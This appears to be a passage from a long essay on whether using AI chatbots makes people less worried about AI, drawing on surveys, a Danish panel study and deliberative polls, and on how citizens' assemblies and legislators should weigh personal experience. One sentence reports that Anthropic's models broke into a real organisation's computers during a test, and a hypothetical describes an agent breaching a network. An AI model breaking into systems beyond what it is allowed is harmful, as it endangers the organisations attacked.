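Age groups with more users expect more harm, but in the invented columns, users within each age group expect less harm than non-users. Those columns match Pew's figures after rounding, but the opposite assumption would too. If 51% of young users and 41% of young non-users expected harm, the average for young adults would still be 48%, so Pew's figures by age can't show whether users or non-users expect more harm.

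Young people may worry more about AI for reasons unrelated to their own use of it. Olson notes that unemployment among recent US graduates has climbed to nearly 6%, and a graduate looking for a first job would feel that whether or not they used a chatbot.

The age pattern also depends on the question. When Pew asked in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, the oldest adults were the most worried, at 59%, compared with 55% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In the February survey, the oldest adults were less likely than the youngest to predict harm, but only 15% of them predicted a positive impact. Another 21% weren't sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of the youngest.

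Comparisons between countries have the same weakness as comparisons between age groups. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. But wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways that could explain the fear, including their news media and how much their people have to lose.

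### Did worry rise because use did?

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found more people negative than positive in every one.

But the timing doesn't suggest that using chatbots caused the rise. Worry rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. By February 2026, 44% of adults used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but worry that June was no higher than in 2023. Age groups also moved in different directions between 2024 and 2026.

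| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 → 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% → 66% | 39% → 55% |
| 30–49 | 41% → 61% | 47% → 51% |
| 50–64 | 25% → 42% | 56% → 47% |
| 65 and over | 12% → 23% | 59% → 59% |

Chatbot use rose in all four age groups. Worry rose sharply among the youngest adults, fell among those aged 50 to 64 and stayed the same among the oldest. Pew changed its question about use slightly between the two years, which may have affected those answers. Still, if using chatbots simply made people more worried, or less, worry should have moved in the same direction in every group unless something else outweighed the effect.

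Something other than chatbot use could well have made people more worried. Suppose that events since 2021 had raised the share of worried adults from 37% to 59%, and that using a chatbot then lowered it by 14 points among users. With about half of adults using chatbots, the overall share would be 52%, which is what Pew found. It would have risen by 15 points even though using chatbots reduced worry.

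### Users and non-users in one survey

Pew breaks these answers down by age and party, but testing the claim requires a breakdown by use. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), provides one for worries about work. EIG surveyed more than 1,500 American workers, 64% of whom used AI at work or in their personal lives.

Of these workers, 42% thought AI threatened the number or quality of jobs, and 24% thought it threatened their own career. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than those who did to see a threat to jobs, and 18 points more likely to see one to their own career. If these are raw differences between the groups, about 63% of non-users saw a threat to jobs, compared with 32% of users.

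AI use was the best single predictor of worry, but several pessimistic beliefs together explained more of it. People worried more about AI if they thought America no longer valued hard work, thought good jobs were hard to find, or were dissatisfied with their careers. Of the differences in worry that EIG's analysis could explain, these beliefs accounted for 45 to 47%, use for 37 to 38%, and characteristics such as income and where people live for 16 to 17%.

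Economic position may explain part of the gap in worry between users and non-users. Workers in rural areas, in service jobs or earning less than $50,000 a year were 13 to 19 percentage points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs. Rural workers were also the least likely to use AI, at 49%, while 72% of those earning more than $50,000 used it. A low-paid shop assistant may both worry about AI and not use it because her employer is more likely to replace her with it than to give it to her.

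EIG suggests that using AI may also make people less worried, by showing them what it can't yet do or how it could help them in their work. But a chatbot's failure to reconcile a company's accounts today is weak evidence about accountants' jobs in ten years.

### Which comes first?

People who dislike AI may avoid it, so users could be less worried than non-users even if using AI changes no one's mind. For example, if 42 of 100 workers think AI threatens jobs, and 21 of those 42 take up AI along with 46 of the other 58, then 31% of users and 64% of non-users would think AI threatens jobs.

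| | Use AI | Don't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| See a threat to jobs | 21 | 21 |
| Don't see a threat | 46 | 12 |
| Share who see a threat | 31% | 64% |

The gap is about as large as the one EIG found, yet nobody in the example has changed their mind. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) relates AI use to attitudes in a Pew survey, and it warns that its analysis can't rule out this kind of selection effect.

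In Denmark, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked the same 5,899 people in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks (*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*). By 2024, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT.

| | Used ChatGPT by 2024 | Had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022, thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 62% | 35% |
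| Of those unsure in 2022, thought so in 2024 | 29% | 14% |

The first row is strong evidence of a selection effect, because people who went on to use ChatGPT were already much more positive about AI before they could have tried it. The second row suggests that use had some effect too. Among people who had been unsure, those who used ChatGPT were twice as likely to end up seeing net benefits. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, which about half of the sample had.

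People who already had a view on AI's benefits and risks were less likely to become unsure if they had used ChatGPT, but there was no sign that using it moved them towards either side. Across the whole sample, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Views became more negative among both users and non-users, though less so among users.

Only 13% of the ChatGPT users in this study said they used it often, so the study mostly measured the effect of having tried it. The users' average age was 61, the question covered only healthcare, and people who tried ChatGPT may also have read more favourable news about AI in the meantime. The study is still better evidence than a single survey because it shows what people thought at the start.

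Longer use may not affect people the same way as first use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students trusted the coding assistant Copilot more after first using it in a lecture, and 17% trusted it less. Of those whose trust had risen, 49% trusted it still more after a longer project, but 40% trusted it less. The study measured trust in a coding tool, which isn't the opposite of worry about AI.

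People may also come to see AI as safer because they find it useful. Brauner and colleagues note that, across many technologies, people tend to think that useful things are safe. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot may therefore rate it as less dangerous, although the time saved is no evidence about whether criminals misuse it.

Random assignment would deal with selection, but there is little causal evidence on worry because the randomised experiments have mostly measured other beliefs. Yu and colleagues measured how much time people thought AI saved, and Chen and colleagues measured what mental capacities people attributed to language models.

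### Good for me, bad for society

Many people are content with AI in their own lives but worried about what it will do to everyone else. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes an Elon University poll that asked 1,505 US adults about this in May 2026. The table compares some of the poll's results with those from EIG and Pew.

| Subject | Worry about themselves | Worry about others or society |
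|---|---|---|
| Work (EIG) | 24% see a threat to their own career | 42% see a threat to jobs in general |
| Impact over 20 years (Pew) | 31% expect a negative one on themselves | 40% expect a negative one on society |
| Critical thinking (Rainie and Anderson) | 8% of users say AI has worsened theirs | 55% of adults aren't confident that people will keep theirs |

The two columns are consistent. If AI threatened a quarter of careers, many of the other workers could reasonably call it a threat to jobs. But people may also judge themselves too favorably, particularly on skills such as critical thinking that ordinary use doesn't test. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.

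This gap helps explain how use and worry can rise together. Using a chatbot mostly teaches people how it affects them, and most users report that it helps. Their views about AI's effect on society depend more on what they hear and on their circumstances, though how much varies from one worry to another.

Many people expect AI to harm human relationships, but few chatbot users say it has harmed their own. In the Elon poll, 69% of adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, and Pew Research Center (2025) found that about half expected it to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 7% of adults said chatbots hurt their own relationships, 6% said they helped, and 35% saw no effect either way. Most of the rest didn't use chatbots. Most people who expect AI to weaken human bonds are therefore not describing their own experience. They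 may have seen it happen to a friend or a child, or they may be extrapolating from social media.

Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown among both young adults, who use chatbots most, and older adults, who use them least. In June 2026, 71% of US adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. EIG's results suggest that users worry less than non-users about jobs, and that income and pessimism about work are also linked to how much people worry.

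For some worries, following the news seems to matter more than using AI. In August 2023, Yan, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults about the coming presidential election (*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, 2025). More than four in five were at least somewhat concerned that AI could spread misinformation. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as likely to be concerned as people who hadn't. People who followed AI news more often were more concerned, and so were people who got AI news from television, especially those over 65. Worried people may seek out more news, so this doesn't prove that the coverage worried them.

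Politics also affects some opinions about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president is a more likely explanation than people's experience with chatbots. The parties differ less in how worried they are. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

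The evidence is weaker for privacy and for human survival. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Users and non-users could still differ a lot, since the overall figure would be the same if the two groups were equal in size and 56% of users and 86% of non-users expected less security. Roser reports that a September Quinnipiac poll found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Everyday use, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, doesn't teach people about that threat. Brauner and colleagues cite an argument by Neri and Cozman that public statements by experts make people more aware of such threats.

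### Worried and right are different things

Someone who has become less worried about AI may or may not have become a better judge of it. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of tax questions wrong. Rosa and Viktor each guess its error rate, use it for a month and guess again.

| | First guess | Second guess | Error in first guess | Error in second guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 50% | 30% | 30 points | 10 points |
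| Viktor | 25% | 5% | 5 points | 15 points |

Rosa and Viktor have both become less worried by 20 points. Rosa's judgement has improved and Viktor's has got worse, but a survey of attitudes would record the same change for both. Almost all studies of use and worry measure attitudes in this way, so even a perfect experiment showing that chatbots make people less worried wouldn't show that they make people better judges of risk.

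Comparing the public with experts doesn't solve this problem. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios about AI's future. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged AI's overall value. How much weight to give a risk is partly a question of values, and experts have no special authority on those. Experts may also have chosen their field because they were already hopeful about AI, which would be another selection effect.

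A better measure would score beliefs against what happens. Some risk beliefs allow this much more easily than others.

| Belief | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots often give false or offensive answers | Check a random sample of answers now |
| AI will make personal information less secure | Agree on a measure, such as breaches involving AI, and count them each year |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Wait for years, then estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI |
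| AI will weaken human bonds | Follow people's friendships for years and try to rule out other causes |
| AI could threaten human survival | No direct way, but forecasts of earlier warning signs can be scored |

Tolsdorf and colleagues' questions about chatbots' answers fall into the first row. Researchers could ask the same people how often a chatbot goes wrong, then test the chatbot to see whether frequent users' lower estimates are more accurate. Answers to most opinion polls can't be scored for accuracy because of their wording. Someone who is "very concerned" about human survival might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or at 60%. Being very concerned isn't wrong even at 1%, since risk depends on severity as well as probability.

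Pollsters could instead ask people for the probability of a specific event by a specific date, and record how much they use AI. Suppose they had asked in early 2025 how likely it was that, by the end of 2026, an AI model would break into a real organisation's computers during a test. Anthropic's models did so, so anyone who had answered 5% would have a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. With many such questions, researchers could check whether people who use AI every day forecast more accurately than people who have never tried it.

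## How much should personal experience count in public decisions about AI?

In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members at random or to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. For an assembly on AI, organisers have to decide how much it matters whether members have used AI themselves.

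People who work on public input disagree about how much personal experience with AI should count. Some think everyone who helps govern AI should use the best versions of it. Others think the public's role is to speak about values and about how AI affects people's lives, which doesn't require knowing anything about frontier models. A third group wants people to hear evidence and discuss it before giving their opinions.

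### Should people who govern AI have to use it?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, urges readers of his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) to try AI on everything they do, within legal and ethical limits, because nobody else can tell them where it will help with their job. He also tells them to assume they will never use a worse AI than the one they have now.

The argument is stronger for officials, who write rules for other people. Someone can read a chatbot's text before acting on it, but an agent may send a payment itself. An official who has only seen chatbots might require a person to review every answer and forget to cover the actions agents take.

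In the survey behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 24% of financial regulators used no foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Firms were more likely than regulators to use OpenAI's models (76% versus 48%). These figures describe organisations, so they don't show whether individual officials use chatbots at home.

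Using AI would probably help officials with practical matters, such as noticing that a consultant's description of AI is two years out of date. Karpathy noticed within weeks that agents had improved because he used them every day, but daily use hadn't helped him predict the improvement. An official who uses the best model only to shorten memos would notice even less, and some risks stay hidden from ordinary users however much they use AI.

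Officials can also mistake a chatbot's answers for evidence. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT gave ten reasons. The government said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials. The exchange showed what ChatGPT could write in 2025, but it was poor evidence about British businesses because no businesses were surveyed to produce it. Few such cases are public because ministers seldom have to publish their conversations with chatbots.

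### What people know without using AI

The basic idea of deliberative democracy, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, is that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign similarly wants everyone affected by a community's decision about AI to inform that decision.

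Many of those people do not use the system in question. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on AI. The law deals with software that helps make decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing or healthcare, and not with chatbots. If such software rejects a woman's rental application without explanation, she knows what that is like whether or not she has ever used ChatGPT.

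Some questions also need very little knowledge of AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of 734 people surveyed in French-speaking Switzerland said AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes the round on agents in its international Global Dialogues surveys. About eight in ten of more than a thousand participants wanted AI to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if that made it slower. A majority of participants used AI every day, so non-users had little influence on that result.

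But most policy questions involve facts as well as values. Suppose a government is considering a law that would make companies test new models for hacking ability before release. The table shows three imaginary voters' estimates of the chance that an untested model will cause a serious attack, and how high that chance would have to be for each to want the law.

| Voter | Estimated chance of an attack | Would want the law above | Opinion now | Opinion if good evidence puts the chance at 5% |
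|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 20% | 10% | For | Against |
| Luca | 1% | 2% | Against | For |
| Grace | 20% | 2% | For | For |

Amira and Luca both change sides when they see the evidence, although their values stay the same. Each sets their own threshold, which no expert can correct, but their estimates can be wrong, and using a chatbot at home would do little to improve them. A poll that covered only support for the law would show two in favour and one against both times, without showing that two of the three had changed their minds.

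### Does more knowledge settle disagreements?

Scientists and officials have often hoped that a better-informed public would agree with them more. Critics call the assumption that disagreement comes from missing knowledge the deficit model. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) tested it by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more positive about science. The correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The link varied little between countries but more between areas of science.

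Researchers who compare the public with people who build AI sometimes reach a conclusion close to the deficit model. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry.

| Opinion | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is negative now | 83% | 46% |
| AI's impact on society will be negative in the future | 77% | 51% |
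| Companies should not train AI on copyrighted work without explicit consent | 90% | 64% |
| Companies should be allowed to | 4% | 31% |

Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so their sample doesn't represent the public. Their respondents were far gloomier about AI than those in Pew's random samples. They conclude that the public needs to be better informed and that practitioners should engage more with people outside the industry.

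Better information might not close the gap between practitioners and the public on copyright. A novelist who learns how a model was trained on her books may object more strongly than before. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners can benefit from easy access to data, while many members of the public fear for their jobs. The two groups may therefore want different copyright rules even if they understand training equally well.

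Sometimes the public knows things that experts don't. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after rain brought fallout from the Chernobyl accident to their hills in 1986 (*Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, 1992). Government scientists banned the sale of sheep and expected the ban to last three weeks. They had based their forecast on clay soils, which hold radioactive caesium, but the hills had acid peat soils, where grass kept absorbing it. Some farms faced restrictions until 2012. When scientists fenced sheep into test plots, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would not thrive there, and the scientists later gave up the experiment.

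The farmers knew about the hills and sheep that the policy covered, though they had no special knowledge of caesium. By the same reasoning, officials who write rules for AI in call centres should ask the people who work there. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has no comparable knowledge of call centres, or of models that companies haven't released.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), by the American sociologist Steven Epstein, describes another way for lay people to become experts. AIDS activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about drug trials. They objected to rules that excluded patients who were taking other medicines, and warned that desperate patients would break such rules. Researchers came to accept some of these arguments, and activists won seats on the committees that oversaw trials. The activists had learned how patients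 behave by having the disease or caring for people who did, but they also had to study. Their success is a reason to brief people as well as ask about their experiences.

### What a weekend of deliberation changes

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed a method called Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. Then they survey the same people again. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the aim as learning "what an informed public would like AI technologies to do for them".

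The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several Deliberative Polls on AI with Meta. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, while a control group of 1,108 took both surveys without deliberating (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A year later, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

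The lab tested participants' knowledge before and after. The table shows the share of Americans who answered correctly at the first and the most recent of these events.

| Question | 2023, before | 2023, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are hallucinations? | 34.0% | 49.6% | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| What data do language models train on? | 19.5% | 24.4% | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| How do chatbots work? (2023) / How do AI models learn? (2025) | 29.5% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% |
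| What is frontier AI? | not asked | not asked | 51.2% | 78.7% |

People who deliberated learned terms better than they learned how AI works. The researchers say this was also true of the 2025 event. An exercise like the one in which Finnish students trained a tiny language model might help people understand how AI works, though it would take up much of a weekend.

The table also allows a rough comparison between briefings and ordinary use. Many more Americans were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, yet the share of participants who knew what hallucinations are before any briefing was only 4 percentage points higher, a difference that may be due to chance. Each event raised that share by about 16 points. The two samples differed, and the questions may have been worded differently, but the result fits the surveys in which users knew no more than non-users about how chatbots work.

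Deliberation also made people more positive about AI. In all ten national samples from the three events, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 points in Turkey. Among Americans, it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Some of the increase may be due to the briefing, and some to participants enjoying the weekend of discussion.

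Taking part rarely changed which side was ahead on questions of value. In 2025, participants rated 27 proposals about what AI glasses should record and who should make the rules. On every proposal, the side with more support before the event still had more afterwards, though the size of the majority and the number of people without an opinion changed.

| Proposal about AI glasses | Before | After |
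|---|---|---|
| The glasses should decide for themselves what to record: oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The same proposal: don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| The wearer should control when they record: support | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| There should be no rules on using them in public: oppose | 47.9% | 64.5% |

This supports the view that the public can judge values without a briefing. A good poll would have predicted the winning side on all 27 proposals. It would have been less accurate about how strongly people felt after hearing the arguments, which matters to a legislator deciding whether a rule will last.

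A separate forum on agents that same month brought together 503 people in the United States and India, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft taking part alongside Meta. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to those tasks if the agent needed the user's final approval. The Global Dialogues survey, which involved no deliberation, found the same preference for agents that ask permission.

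### Did users and non-users change their minds differently?

About 60% of participants in the 2023 event had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally agreed, but non-users were more cautious where they differed. The gaps were widest in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to think people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, and about 20 points more likely to want chatbots to be humanlike.

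Most gaps between users and non-users narrowed slightly over the weekend as both groups moved towards each other, though in Brazil this was largely because non-users became more supportive. On whether chatbots should be allowed to say things that some people find offensive, the two groups moved closer together in Germany, slightly further apart in Spain, and further apart in Brazil. Brazilian non-users turned against a proposal to allow this as long as users were informed, and the gap became the largest in Brazil on any question. Hearing the arguments doesn't necessarily bring people together, perhaps because some non-users learned for the first time what a chatbot might say.

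Some non-users tried a chatbot between the two surveys, which makes it harder to separate the effects of use from those of briefing. The share of Americans who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, equivalent to about 29% of the original non-users. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% around the 2024 event. The changes in knowledge and opinion therefore reflect briefing, discussion and, for some people, a first try. To separate these effects, organisers could randomly divide non-users into three groups and give one the briefing, one a chatbot to use at home, and one both.

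### Who asks the questions?

Organisers of public input choose the topic, the proposals and the experts, and companies have organised or paid for much of this input. Malkin and Alnemr reviewed deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta sells AI glasses, and none of the 27 proposals at its forum on AI glasses was to ban them in public places. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, but 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

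Some companies have gone further and trained a model on the results. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most popular rules into a set of principles and trained a model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. In tests of language and maths, the model did as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less social bias. Participants in this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, said what they wanted from a chatbot, but Anthropic decided how much difference their answers would make.

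Universities and public bodies may be better placed to host these discussions. In the Swiss survey, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, then held a four-day assembly of 40 residents in November 2025. They heard about AI on the first day, deliberated without using it, and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by people.

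Other assemblies have taken on practical subjects. In late 2024, a jury of 24 people in Ireland made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Residents have plenty of relevant experience here because they deal with the county's services.

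People have almost no personal experience that bears on how fast frontier AI should advance, the question that the political scientist Hélène Landemore wants a citizens' assembly to take up. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that companies and governments would prefer a slower race to build more powerful AI if they could trust each other to slow down. That trust requires independent checks and a witness whom every side believes. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of the companies and of national governments.

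Its independence would give it an advantage over evaluators whom the companies invite in. But its members would rely entirely on experts to learn the state of AI, so the choice of experts would matter far more than it did in Snohomish County. Members couldn't tell from their own use of chatbots whether an expert was exaggerating.

### Showing AI to legislators

A demonstration can show people things about AI that they can't learn from using it themselves. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI with a recording of what sounded like his voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the remarks. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The evening before the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives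 over dinner.

Both demonstrations proved that something was possible, but neither showed how often it happened. The senators learned that software could imitate one of them well, but not how many people criminals had fooled with it. The representatives saw what a company's chief executive chose to show them. Conferences such as the Ashby Workshops also put policymakers through scenario exercises and simulations, according to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026). These help people think through a crisis, but the outcome depends on the assumptions built into the scenario.

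Critics object that whoever chooses the demonstration steers the conclusion, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose an agent completes a certain job half the time. A salesperson who runs it ten times beforehand is 99.9% certain to have at least one success to show, and an opponent who does the same is just as certain to have a failure. If they showed these real recordings to two different committees, the committees would come away with opposite views of the same agent.

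Showing only the average would also mislead, because some decisions depend on the best result. If an agent breaks into a well-defended network once in 100 attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting in. A patient who asks a chatbot for the right dose, however, usually gets one answer and acts on it. Legislators working on cybercrime therefore need to see the best performance, while those deciding whether a hospital may rely on AI need to see typical performance and the worst mistakes.

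Researchers have rarely, if ever, tested legislators' judgment of AI before and after a demonstration. They could survey them both times, as a Deliberative Poll does, and ask each legislator to estimate how often the agent succeeds at ten kinds of task. They could then run the agent on those tasks to see whether the demonstration made the estimates more or less accurate.

### Designing polls and assemblies

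The experience that matters depends on the decision. The table gives four examples.

| Decision | People whose experience bears on it | What a briefing should add |
|---|---|---|
| Must a chatbot say that it's a machine? | Anyone, including non-users | Very little |
| May landlords use AI to screen tenants? | Tenants and landlords | How often the software is wrong, and about whom |
| May pupils wear AI glasses in class? | Pupils, teachers and parents | What the glasses record and who can see it |
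| Should companies slow the development of frontier models? | Almost nobody outside the companies and their testers | What tests have found, and why experts disagree |

A poll that treats AI use as a yes-or-no question shows little about how experience shapes opinion. Pollsters should ask which products people have used, for what and how recently, and whether they paid. Many people can't name the version they have, so the questionnaire could show pictures of the products or tell people where to find the version name.

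Questions should also separate what people expect from what they want.

| Common question | Better questions |
|---|---|
| Do you use AI? | Which of these products have you used in the past month? What was the hardest thing you asked it to do? |
| Should the law require companies to test new models? | How likely is a serious attack using an untested model in the next five years? How likely would it have to be for you to want the law? |
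| Are you worried about AI and jobs? | Do you expect your occupation to employ fewer people in 2030? If it did, who should pay for retraining? |

Organisers need to seek out non-users. EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and got 734 replies. It thinks the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Only 13% of respondents had used no AI tool in the past year. In an assembly of 40, that would be about five people, or one at each table of eight. The volunteers were also more educated than the other respondents, and EPFL corrected for that by adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection. It could have done the same for AI use. A letter that says "you don't need to know anything about AI" might help, and so would the chance to reply on paper.

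Participants should also get to try the product under discussion, if there is one. The researchers who ran the forum on AI glasses concluded that first-hand experience would help people understand what the glasses can do. Half of each group could wear the glasses for an hour while the other half sat opposite, not knowing whether they were being recorded, and then the two halves could swap.

When an assembly watches an AI demonstration, its members should choose some of the tasks, and people who don't work for the AI company should choose the rest. The presenter should run each task ten times and show every result. Organisers should publish the tasks and results so that anyone can check whether the assembly saw a fair sample.

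Recommendations also need a date, because the technology they address changes. Participants discussed chatbots in October 2023, and by October 2024 the lab was briefing people on agents that could act for them. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent UK assembly on AI and society, which could revisit its advice after such changes.
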